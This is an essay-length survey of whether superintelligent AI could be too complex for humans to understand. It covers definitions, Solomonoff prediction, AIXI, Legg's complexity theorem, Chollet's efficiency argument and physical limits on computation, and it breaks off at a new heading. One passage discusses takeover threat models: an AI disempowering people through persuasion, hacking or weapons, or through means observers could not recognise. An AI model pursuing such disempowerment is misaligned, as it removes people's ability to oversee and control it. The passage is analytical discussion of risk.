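# Whether superintelligent systems could be too complex for humans to understand

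## What it would mean for a mind to be beyond human understanding

"Superintelligence" usually means an artificial system that would far exceed humans, including large groups of experts, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers who take the prospect seriously disagree about whether people could understand such a system. Some expect it to think in ways that no human could follow, even with patience and a good explanation. Others answer that the structure of the world limits what any mind can do, and that humans already have the general principles a mind needs. The debate draws on the philosophy of mind, the theory of computation and the record of machines that already outperform people at particular tasks. It also matters for safety, because people who cannot follow a machine's thinking may fail to notice that it is going wrong.

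Part of the disagreement is over what "understand" means. Writers on AI have defined superintelligence with some care since the 1960s, but they have defined understanding less carefully. One person can therefore say that nobody understands a certain machine, another can say that its engineers understand it perfectly well, and both can be right because they mean different things by the word.

### Definitions of superintelligence

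In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, which could do the same in turn. Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement.

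Good expected to understand the first such machine at least in part. He thought it would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that his own theory of how groups of brain cells work together would explain some of its behaviour. He declined to predict how later machines, designed by other machines, would work, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Yet in the next sentence he supposed that humans would probably build the machine in their own image, so both sides of the present dispute could cite the passage.

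The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea of superintelligence its current name and definition. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His later and better-known definition, in the book *Superintelligence*, also requires a large lead over humans in virtually all domains of interest. Both definitions exclude systems that greatly exceed people in only one or a few domains. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calls such systems "savants" and counts both a pocket calculator and a protein-folding predictor among them.

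Bostrom distinguished three forms that superintelligence could take, which *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes from his book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the book, compares these forms to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

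These forms would strain human understanding in different ways. A human mind copied onto a computer and run a thousand times faster than a brain would get through a thousand years of thought in one calendar year. A mailing-list *FAQ* on superintelligence points out that the outside world would seem to such a mind to slow down a thousandfold. Each thought would still be of a kind that a human could have, but there would be too many for an observer to follow. With a collective, each member's contribution might be ordinary while nobody could take in the whole, as happens in large companies and government departments.

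Quality superintelligence is the difficult case. The same FAQ gives the standard illustration, that a dog's brain would not become equivalent to a human one however much it was sped up, and reports that some people think a machine could be to us as we are to dogs. *Superintelligence 5* describes this form as the ability to carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot carry out in practice, and explains it by comparing humans with other animals, or people who have some cognitive capability with people who lack it. The words "in practice" leave open whether a human could manage the same task given a few million years and enough paper. Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the others, so in his terms they share the same "indirect reach" but differ in "direct reach", the tasks they are good at straight away.

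*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes artificial general intelligence (AGI) from artificial superintelligence (ASI). An AGI performs at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, while an ASI outperforms large collectives of experts on virtually all tasks. To illustrate, the paper describes a team of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. An ASI must reliably beat that team and take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. It can be one machine or millions of copies acting in parallel, so Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence could both qualify.

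The 2010 date matters because a bar set at "what humans can do" rises whenever people's tools improve. In the extreme case, as Genewein and colleagues observe, humans could match a superintelligence at anything by first building one and then letting it solve the problem. Freezing technology at its 2010 level rules this out. The same difficulty applies to understanding, since people also understand more when they have better tools.

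All of these definitions are based on performance, and none of them settles whether humans could later learn how a system outperformed them. A system might beat ten thousand experts at everything and explain each result in a way that a good graduate student could absorb in a month, or it might leave behind something that no one ever made sense of. Being far more capable than us is therefore not enough to show that a system is beyond our understanding. Most of the arguments on this subject are attempts to supply the missing premise or to show that nobody can.

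### What there is to understand, and how well

When an AI system proposes a new drug, a chemist might fail to understand any of three things. The first is the system's inner workings, which are the stored numbers and the operations on them that led to this molecule. The second is the output, which is the molecule itself and why it acts as it does in the body. The third is the subject matter, the biology of the disease, which the system may have mastered well beyond what textbooks cover.

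Someone can fail to understand one of these and still understand the others. The chemist may see exactly how the molecule blocks an enzyme without knowing how the machine found it, or she may know the machine's design down to the last line of code without understanding the disease. Arguments about superintelligence often start from the fact that the inner workings of present-day neural networks are hard to understand, and conclude that a superintelligence could make discoveries no human could grasp. That conclusion needs a separate argument, because it is about the subject matter of the discoveries rather than the workings of the machine.

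Understanding also comes in grades. At the low end, a person can predict a result, as fishermen did with tide tables without knowing anything about gravity, or check that a result is right once someone has produced it. Following the whole derivation and seeing that every step is valid is more demanding. A still higher grade is grasping why the result is true, well enough to explain it to someone else and apply it to new cases. From here on, "understanding" without qualification means this last grade.

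The grades of understanding don't always build on one another. A person can check a finished jigsaw puzzle at a glance, even though no one could have predicted where each piece would go. Many students have followed a proof and agreed with every line, yet had no sense of why the theorem holds.

Whether a mind is beyond human understanding also depends on who is trying to understand it, which could be one unaided person, a person with paper, instruments and software, or humanity as a whole over several decades. Probably no single person understands every part of a modern airliner, but the engineering profession does. Tools raise a harder problem when they are themselves AI systems explaining the work of stronger ones. The definition of understanding provides at least a test. If the person can afterwards explain the matter herself and handle new cases, the tool has helped her understand it.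 If she can only repeat the tool's assurance, she has a kind of check, whose reliability depends on the tool.

People may be able to understand something in principle, given unlimited time, memory and tools, but not in practice, with the time and means they have. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) drew this distinction in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He granted that humans can perhaps, in principle, comprehend the behaviour of any machine they build "sooner or later". But he warned that comprehension might take as long as the machine's own operation, or not come within any given number of years or generations. He thought speed alone could cause this, even if the machine were no cleverer than its makers, because people might not work out how it did a task until long after it had finished.

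### A pocket calculator

The phrase "we do not understand it" leaves a lot unspecified, even when applied to a pocket calculator. Suppose a shopkeeper types in 1,522,756, presses the square-root key and reads 1,234 on the display. She learned arithmetic at school but has never opened the case. Whether she understands the calculator depends on what we mean by understanding it.

She could not have predicted the output, 1,234, without a long struggle, but she can check it in a minute or two by multiplying 1,234 by itself by hand.

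Now suppose that the chip finds roots by a very old method. It starts with a guess, divides the number by the guess, and takes the average of the guess and the quotient as its next guess, then repeats. From a starting guess of 1,000, the division gives about 1,523, and the average is about 1,261. Another round gives 1,234.3, and one more gives 1,234.00004. With the method written on a card, the shopkeeper could follow every step and reproduce the answer, but she might still not understand why it works.

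The method for finding square roots stops seeming like a trick once someone notices that when the guess is too small, the quotient is too large, and vice versa. The true root always lies between them, so repeatedly averaging the two closes in on it. Someone who sees this understands why the method works. She can explain it to someone else and, with a small adjustment, use it to find cube roots.

The shopkeeper knows nothing about the circuit inside the calculator that carries out the division. An engineer with the circuit diagram can explain any part of it, so he understands the device in principle and in general. But he cannot follow a particular run in practice, because the chip goes through more steps in a second than he could trace on paper in a working day. Mathematicians understood the subject matter, the arithmetic of square roots, long before anyone built a calculator.

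So the shopkeeper understands the device's answer but not its circuit. "Nobody understands it" is true if it means that nobody can keep up with the chip in real time, but false if it means that the device has some part no human can understand.

Most people cannot predict the next figure a calculator will show, yet calculators are not beyond human understanding. A calculator is far too simple to prove anything about superintelligence, but the example shows that "beyond human understanding" should mean more than that one unaided person could not predict what a system will do next. The claim worth arguing over is that humanity, with its tools and decades to spend, could not grasp why a superintelligence's results hold. Between these two are claims about practice: that people could grasp why the results hold, but only slowly, only with the system's help, or only after it no longer mattered.

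### The dispute and why it matters

David Manheim, who works on risks from AI, argues that either superintelligence is bounded in complexity and capability, and humans can follow its actions, or it is unbounded and can reach levels that humans cannot understand. His model for the bounded case is superhuman chess, where the machine still plays chess and people can mostly follow the games. He allows that the answer may differ between domains. An AI that plans cities, for instance, has reason to stay understandable however clever it is, because a city that baffled its residents would be a bad place to live.

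To illustrate the unbounded case, Manheim imagined a composer whose music sounds like static to us but has a brilliant structure. He later withdrew the comparison because it is easy to make a pattern that nobody can decipher, and humans do it too when they set puzzles that no one can solve. He wanted to know whether domains that matter, such as medicine or steering human societies, have solutions that a superintelligence could understand robustly and humans could not. This is a better question because it doesn't treat being hard to decipher as evidence of depth.

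Manheim's two possibilities also link how capable a system is to whether humans can explain what it does, but these can vary independently. A system's capability might have no ceiling near the human level, yet people might still be able to explain each of its achievements after the fact. It is also possible that a system of quite limited ability might produce results that no one can explain.

Whether some levels of thought are beyond the reach of human minds affects what a loss of control would look like. Manheim thought that if none are, people would more probably be disempowered than suddenly eliminated. The means would then be recognisable, such as money, persuasion, hacking or new weapons, and people who know what to look for can watch for them and prepare. If some levels are beyond human reach, a takeover might use means that nobody would identify as a threat even while observing them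 directly.

Being able to recognise a system's methods would not guarantee safety, however. A common reply to Manheim's question is that a good teacher could perhaps explain a nuclear bomb to someone from the sixteenth century, but that this would make no difference to a war between sixteenth-century Britain and the present-day United States. Wiener had already argued that human understanding of a machine must develop in step with the machine's performance to ward off disaster, just as a driver must react quickly enough to brake before hitting a wall. He also retold the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to fetching water and cannot make it stop. Wiener remarked that the boy might have drowned before he found the right spell, even if it had been somewhere in his master's library.

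On one view, humans could understand anything a superintelligence does or discovers, given enough time and the right tools, because the world limits what any mind can achieve and humans already have the general principles that a mind needs. On the opposing view, a sufficiently advanced system would think in ways, and arrive at truths, that no human could grasp with any amount of time, tools or teaching.

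## Intelligence as efficient use of an environment's structure

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave the best-known illustration of how surroundings shape what a mind does in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). An ant walking home across a beach heads roughly for its nest and goes round whatever is in the way. Its path is full of turns and detours because the sand is uneven, but someone who saw only a drawing of the path might credit the ant with an elaborate plan. Simon thought that people, too, are fairly simple, and that much of the apparent complexity of their behaviour comes from their surroundings.

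Simon used the ant to explain behaviour, but an environment can also limit performance. Suppose the nest is ten metres away in a straight line and the ant walks fourteen. A cleverer ant could take a shorter path, but no ant could save more than four metres. A task's headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best performance possible. If most tasks that matter have little headroom, a superintelligence would do them better than we do without being a fundamentally different kind of mind.

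### The argument from the rounder ball

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI capabilities, gave the argument its best-known recent form. In March 2026 posts quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, he argued that intelligence is a "conversion ratio" with an upper limit. Raising it, he wrote, is less like making a tower taller and more like "making the ball rounder", and a nearly spherical ball can't get much rounder. He granted that smart individuals are not quite at the limit, and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thought people could get most of these advantages too, by using external tools.

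The posts use Chollet's definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, after allowing for its prior knowledge, its amount of experience, and the generalization difficulty of the tasks, meaning how far they required it to go beyond that experience. If two systems reach the same skill, the one that started with less knowledge and had less practice is more intelligent.

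*Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), a blog post about Chollet's paper, discusses OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2. It played for the equivalent of 45,000 years, while professional players spend less than ten years learning the game. It beat human players at first, but after a few days of practice they could beat it. By Chollet's measure, the professionals are far more intelligent than the system even when they lose, unless people's prior knowledge accounts for the whole difference.

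The argument that the environment bounds intelligence then runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns experience into skill.
2. Any environment contains a limited amount of structure that a mind could use.
3. So there is a best possible rate of turning experience into skill, which no mind can exceed.
4. Humans, with their notebooks, computers and institutions, are already close to that rate.
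5. So no further principle of thought remains that would produce a mind of a different order from ours.

The first four steps draw on Chollet's posts, but the conclusion that a superintelligence would think in ways humans could understand also requires the fifth. In 2017, Chollet argued separately against an intelligence explosion, the idea that self-improving machines would soon far surpass humans. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) disputes that argument.

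The opening definition is reasonable, but it narrows the conclusion, because an upper limit on efficiency does not set an upper limit on what a system can know or do. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person, but had read every scientific paper and never forgot one, would be no more intelligent than a person in Chollet's sense. It might still outperform every team of experts, and so count as a superintelligence under the definitions that Bostrom and others use.

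### The best possible learner

The claim that an optimum exists has mathematical support, beginning with work Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. In the simplest version of his problem, a predictor sees a stream of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time, and gives a probability for the next one. A process that a computer could simulate generates the stream, but the predictor does not know which process.

Solomonoff's solution uses what researchers now call Kolmogorov complexity, written K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very low K, because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

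Solomonoff's predictor starts with every possible program as a hypothesis. It gives a hypothesis of complexity K a starting weight of about 2^(−K), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. As symbols arrive, it raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted them and lowers the weight of the others. Its forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

In 1978 Solomonoff proved how well this works. At each step, take the difference between the predictor's probability for a 1 and the true probability, and square it. Add up the squares over the whole endless stream. The expected total is never more than

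(ln 2 / 2) × K,

where K is the complexity of the process that generates the stream. The proof is short. The true process is one of the hypotheses, with a weight of at least 2^(−K), so the weighted average never gives a stream less than 2^(−K) times its true probability. Taking logarithms turns this factor into a total loss of at most K × ln 2, measured as relative entropy, a standard gauge of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A general inequality says that the squared error at each step is at most half the relative entropy at that step, which gives the bound.

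For a process with a K of 1,000 bits, the bound is 0.3466 × 1,000, or about 347. On a stream with no randomness, a predictor that learns nothing and always gives even odds has a squared error of 0.25 per symbol, so its total passes 347 in fewer than 1,400 symbols. The total for Solomonoff's predictor never reaches 347, so its errors must shrink towards zero. If it has to name the next symbol instead of giving probabilities, it makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses, because each wrong guess at least halves the probability it had given to the stream as a whole, and that probability cannot fall below 2^(−1,000).

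An environment contains a limited amount of usable structure, which can be measured in bits. If a process takes 1,000 bits to describe, a predictor has about 1,000 bits to learn, and once it has learned them it cannot improve further. If the process involves chance, learning it means learning the correct probabilities, so even someone with a perfect model of a fair die will guess wrong five times in six on average.

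Prediction is only part of intelligence, since a mind also has to act. Marcus Hutter extended the theory to agents that act in an environment and receive rewards, and in 2007 he and Shane Legg used this work to define a measure of intelligence. Both later contributed to *From AGI to ASI*. Their measure, the Legg–Hutter score, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, and simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits, so that their weights were 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simple environment and 0 in the other would score about 0.113. Another agent that earned 0.5 in the simple environment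 and 1 in the other would score about 0.063.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had already defined. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and weights the hypotheses as Solomonoff did. Before each action, it calculates the weighted average reward of every possible course of action across the hypotheses and takes the first step of the best one. It explores without being separately instructed to, because it tries something new whenever the information is likely to increase its later reward. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is therefore the best agent on the weighted average, though another agent may beat it in a particular environment.

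No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that has stopped producing output will ever produce more. Programs can approximate AIXI more closely with more computation, but Genewein and colleagues note that the amount brute-force versions need grows very rapidly for each modest gain. This fits Chollet's comparison to a ball that becomes harder to improve as it gets rounder.

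AIXI also shows that people can understand the general principle behind a mind, even an optimal one, without being able to follow how it reaches its conclusions. Its definition takes up a few lines, and a good student can learn why no agent outscores it. But nobody could follow its reasoning about a particular decision, because that reasoning involves infinitely many hypotheses.

### An optimum relative to what?

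Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, which is the computer or programming language used to measure the length of programs. This choice has a limited effect on prediction. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a translating program, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to the complexity. If the translator takes 500 bits, a process with a complexity of 1,000 bits on one machine has a complexity of at most 1,500 bits on the other, and the bound on squared error rises from 347 to about 520.

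For agents, the damage can be much worse, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it took, whereas a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. The shortest program on a reference machine could describe a world where any departure from a fixed routine brings lasting ruin. An AIXI built on that machine would start out nearly certain that it lives in such a world. It would keep to the routine, never find out that it is wrong, and might do badly by any ordinary standard. It would be optimal only if the person scoring it used the same reference machine. Jan Leike and Hutter published results of this kind in 2015, and *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) quotes their conclusion that the problem "undermines all existing optimality properties for AIXI".

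Bennett traces the problem to theorists treating software as a mind separate from the hardware and surroundings that determine what it does. He proposes his own upper bound on intelligence, based on how much a rule permits rather than how briefly it can be written. The best learner picks the least restrictive rule that fits the examples so far, and Bennett cites proofs that this rule is the most likely to hold in new cases. He also defines the "utility of intelligence" for a task as the gap between the least and most restrictive rules that get it right. Greater intelligence brings little benefit where this gap is small, as he expects it to be in driving and in looking for meaning in random noise.

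Bennett's bound doesn't require choosing a reference machine, but it depends on other choices, such as assuming that all tasks are equally likely, and on the vocabulary in which a system can represent its situation. He concludes that real systems cannot reach the bound because their vocabularies are finite, and that advanced AI will be safer and more limited than earlier theory suggested. The bound supports the claim that a ceiling exists. It also suggests that one mind could outdo another by having a better vocabulary for a task, which is close to the fear that a machine could have concepts people lack.

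### Where humans stand

None of this theory shows that humans are near the optimum. Solomonoff's bound applies to his own predictor, and there is no matching result for people. Nobody can compute a person's Legg–Hutter score exactly, because nobody can compute K in general. Chollet's ratio has a similar problem. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* points out that generalization difficulty depends on the shortest program that reaches a given level of skill, and that there seems to be no way to find it.

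On some tasks, people are far from the theoretical best. For example, a cipher-like program of 1,000 bits can produce a stream of bits with no visible pattern. Solomonoff's predictor would make at most 1,000 wrong guesses on this stream, while a person would do no better than chance and get about 500,000 of the first million bits wrong. An ordinary computer would not help much, since there are about 10^301 programs of that length to try.

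A defender of Chollet can fairly reply that any machine anyone could build would also fail the same task. The relevant optimum is the best that a mind with limited computation can do, which depends on computational hardness as well as learning. No one has calculated that optimum, so the reply removes the evidence that humans are far from it but provides no evidence that they are close.

The defender can also say that people don't care about environments like ciphers, but then the result depends on the choice of tasks. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* compares intelligence with physical fitness. Fitness seems a sensible notion, but if it is defined as performance at an average location in the solar system, every human has a fitness of zero. The post adds that people have an instinct for geometry in two and three dimensions but find even the simplest four-dimensional problems impossible.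 If the test consists of tasks like those that shaped the human brain, we should expect humans to score well, and their score shows little about other tasks.

Alex Towell makes this objection in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a blog post replying to Chollet. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, that no method is best on all problems, and concludes that the human ball is round only in the directions that evolution tested. The theorem supports him less than he suggests, because it counts all possible problems equally, and most of those have no pattern to find. The real world plainly has patterns, and the theorem does not apply to Solomonoff's weighting, which favours simple worlds. But Towell's objection holds without the theorem, because evolution selected human brains on a narrow range of problems and science and engineering now pose others. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel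 also reject a single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), and expect AI systems to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others.

Comparisons between humans and machines do not settle the matter either, because they show which is ahead but not how much better than both a system could be. Towell accepts that people learn very efficiently. As evidence, he cites their score of about 85% on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to test reasoning from few examples, and he says AI systems do significantly worse. People no longer lead on the first version of ARC, where "Claude Opus 5" (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reports a verified score of 97.5% for that model. AI systems had far more training data than any person, so their scores do not show that they learn more efficiently.

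The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more testable claim in a passage that Noahpinion quotes. They argue that chess is unusual, and that human limitations leave room for AI to far outperform people in relatively few real-world tasks. In many others, they expect chance inherent in the task to cause a high "irreducible error", and human performance to be near the limit already. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, had made a similar guess using the mathematician Terence Tao as an example. Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but Smith guessed that he would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when discussing where to have lunch, perhaps because nobody could be much better at choosing.

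This is the most plausible form of the claim that humans are near the ceiling, because it treats each task separately and makes predictions that could turn out false. It is also much narrower than Chollet's claim. Even if it is right about elections and lunch, it leaves open how far humans are from the ceiling in drug design, hacking or mathematics.

Even where there is little room for improvement, the remaining gains may matter a great deal. Suppose a project takes 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about one such project in 23,000. A worker who is right 99.9% of the time, a difference of only 0.9 percentage points per step, will finish more than one in three.

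Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, at least when many systems work together. They expect diminishing returns or hard limits on computation to determine where it stops. Much of their case rests on advantages that Chollet distinguishes from intelligence, such as faster processing, larger working memory, perfect copying and direct sharing of experience. They and Chollet therefore disagree largely about whether people can make up for these advantages with tools.

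### Notebooks and working memory

Towell thinks this is the weakest point in Chollet's argument. Notebooks and databases can store and retrieve facts, but a person can hold and compare only about seven items in mind at once. Someone who has written down 500 variables must still think about them a few at a time. Towell argues that this person will never see a pattern that involves all 500 jointly and can't be detected in any group of seven.

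Some patterns depend on many variables at once, but people can still understand some of them. For example, suppose a lamp with 500 switches is on when an odd number of them are up and off otherwise. The positions of any 499 switches reveal nothing about whether the lamp is on. Yet the rule fits in one sentence, and anyone can apply it by going along the row and keeping track of whether the count so far is odd or even. Working through a pattern piece by piece therefore doesn't always lose information. The difficulty begins when a pattern involves many variables and has no short description.

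Towell's main example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how its many components all affect one another at once. Biologists had used supercomputers and worked for decades on predicting these shapes before AlphaFold did so accurately. Towell says that no human can follow the reasoning behind AlphaFold's predictions, although people can check a prediction by crystallising the protein.

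Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is a tool that people made and now use. But if every AI system counts as a human tool, then humans with their tools can never fall behind AI, and the claim that they are near the optimum becomes empty. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing technology at its 2010 level in their definition of superintelligence. Using AlphaFold also doesn't amount to understanding if a biologist who gets the right protein shape from it could neither explain that shape nor work out the next one alone.

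Smith develops this into a broader objection. He suggests that nature may contain "cloud laws", regularities that are orderly enough to exploit but too diffuse for a person to intuit or explain to someone else. His example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind human communication, with little success. Large language models then learned to write like people, though no one can say quite how. Smith thinks economics, turbulence or plasma physics might be similar. If so, adding scientists would not help much, because each of them has to grasp part of the pattern and pass it on in words.

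Language supports only part of Smith's case. Children master it, so human brains can evidently cope with its regularities, even if linguists cannot write them all down. Language therefore shows that people can use a pattern every day without being able to explain it, but not that some patterns are usable only by machines. Smith conjectures that such patterns exist but gives no example.

Human organisations already work in a similar way. Smith describes the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors for chip-making machines are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. He says no one at the company knows how it makes glass so well, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread across many employees. The example is good evidence for Chollet's view that groups of people can do far more than individuals, but it gives little reason to think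 that the members of such a group understand what the group can do.

A limited working memory may also help people to understand. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence that people have to build compact models of the world because they take in and pass on information slowly compared with how much they process internally. Machines have much faster inputs and outputs, so they may not need such models and may form different abstractions, or none. If Lawrence is right, a machine and a person could do a task equally well, both close to the optimum, and still share few concepts.

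### Whether one more principle remains to be found

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved a theorem that limits what a machine could achieve by discovering some general principle that human thought lacks. Someone who expects a superintelligence to be of a different order may imagine such a discovery. Solomonoff's theory of prediction is short and covers every computable sequence, but no computer can carry it out. Legg asked whether a method that a computer could carry out might be as short and nearly as general. He allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stopped making mistakes.

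His answer was no. For any predictor, he constructed a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of what the predictor predicts, so the predictor gets every symbol wrong. The program that produces this sequence contains the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its predictions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of roughly n bits or more.

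Legg also showed that little more than n bits is enough. To learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits, a predictor must contain about a million bits, and one exists that needs only about forty more, plus a fixed overhead. A predictor can be much simpler than some of the sequences it learns. For example, one that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, however complicated its beginning. But no simple predictor can learn all sequences up to a high level of complexity.

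The theorem suggests that no master principle would be enough by itself, because principles are ordinarily short, and a predictor that consists of little more than a short principle can learn everything only up to a low level of complexity. A short addition to an already complex predictor might help much more, because such a predictor can perform far below what its size allows. So the theorem does not rule out a brief insight that would greatly improve human thought. But if human brains are computable, no insight would turn one into a universal predictor, and the same goes for a machine that starts from the human level. A mind's complexity limits how general it can be, and it can pass that limit only by gaining more content.

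For the same reason, the theorem supports the view that powerful minds will be complex. Legg concluded that very general prediction methods would be hard or practically impossible to analyse mathematically, and that developing them must at some point become mainly experimental. He also proved a result related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent system of axioms rich enough to state the question has a complexity threshold. For any level above it, predictors exist that learn all sequences up to that level, but no one can use the axioms to prove that a particular predictor does so. Legg estimated that the threshold is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine. A superintelligence that relied on the same axioms would face the same barrier.

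Both sides should be careful with the theorem, because the sequences that force predictors to be complex take an extraordinary amount of computation to produce. Legg showed that one simple predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. By the 300th symbol, this allows about 10^90 steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A physical process is unlikely to produce a sequence that exceeds this limit, so one simple predictor would be enough for the real world if its running time did not matter.

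But time matters, and the simple predictor is far too slow to be practical. To predict the symbol after the nth, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, which comes to about 10^60 steps for n = 100. Legg noted that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include running time. By such a measure, a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. A mind that must act in limited time can therefore be very general only if it has a lot of built-in content, a lot of computing power, or some of each.

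The theorem applies to what is built into a predictor before it sees any data, not to what it then learns. A short learning rule can absorb an enormous amount from experience, which is one reason simple training methods can produce AI systems with very complicated internal workings. The number of bits needed to describe something also doesn't determine how hard it is to understand. A large city's telephone directory contains millions of bits and can't be reproduced by a much shorter program, but nobody finds it hard to understand, whereas a cipher program of 1,000 bits can produce a stream that no one can make sense of. Even if powerful minds must be complex, people might still understand them part by part, as engineers understand an airliner.

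## Limits on prediction and computation

Unlike Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which has unlimited time and exact data, any physical mind has finite energy, limited time and imperfect instruments. Physics, mathematics and computer science set limits on what such a mind can do, whether it is human or superintelligent. Some writers infer that a superintelligence could not get far ahead of people, at least in matters that decide who holds power. Whether they are right depends on how close people already are to these limits.

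### Energy, speed and storage

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A machine that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, can therefore erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. A data centre that draws a gigawatt could erase 50 million times as many. A computer that never erased information could in theory avoid this limit, but engineers have built only prototypes.

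In 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined Einstein's equation for the energy in matter with quantum theory and concluded that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second. His derivation was rough, though later ones give similar figures. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how much information a region of space can store, which depends on the region's size and the energy inside it. For a kilogram of matter in a sphere with a radius of ten centimetres, the limit is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

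These limits are far above the human brain's capacity, so they give no reason to think people are near a ceiling. A common rough estimate of the brain's speed is 10^15 operations a second, about 35 powers of ten below Bremermann's figure.

Physical limits on computation show that no mind can succeed by brute force alone. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit since the planet formed, would have processed about 10^92 bits. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that chess has at least 10^120 possible games. Even a computer that powerful would have to play as good players do, by finding patterns that let it ignore nearly all the possibilities.

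### Chaos

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The standard measure of how fast they grow is the Lyapunov time, the time in which a small error becomes about 2.718 times as large. (The number is e, the base of natural logarithms.) If a forecaster's first measurement is off by d and the Lyapunov time is L, then after a time t the forecast is off by

d × e^(t/L).

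The forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest one the forecaster can tolerate, D. Solving for the time gives the forecast horizon,

T = L × ln(D/d).

Because this formula is logarithmic, even large improvements in instruments extend the horizon modestly. A thousandfold gain in precision adds ln(1,000), or about 6.9, Lyapunov times, and another thousandfold gain adds the same amount again.

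If a storm system has a Lyapunov time of one day, a forecaster who wants to predict its position to within a kilometre can do so for about a week if she first measures it to within a metre, and for two weeks if she measures it to within a millimetre. A superintelligence with a perfect theory of the atmosphere, unlimited computing power and an initial error of one Planck length (about 10^−35 metres, below which distance has no clear meaning in present physics) could do so for only 87 days. Real storms are more complicated, but real forecasts deteriorate in the same way, and after ten days or two weeks the best simulations do little better than the historical average for the date.

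Chaos limits statistical predictions less than detailed ones. Forecasters can predict that January in Oslo will be colder than July, even though they can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next January. A superintelligent system might find statistical patterns that people have missed.

An agent can also steer a system whose undisturbed future it could not have predicted. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers wanted to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet, although it had little fuel left. The paths of small bodies moving under the gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun can be so sensitive that a slight push at the right moment makes a large difference later. The engineers got the spacecraft to the comet in 1985 with small corrections and several passes by the Moon. Such steering requires the agent to keep measuring and correcting. A limit on prediction is less strict as a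 limit on power, because most practical success in an uncertain world depends on this kind of feedback or on preparations that work whatever happens, as a roof does in any weather.

### Hard and undecidable problems

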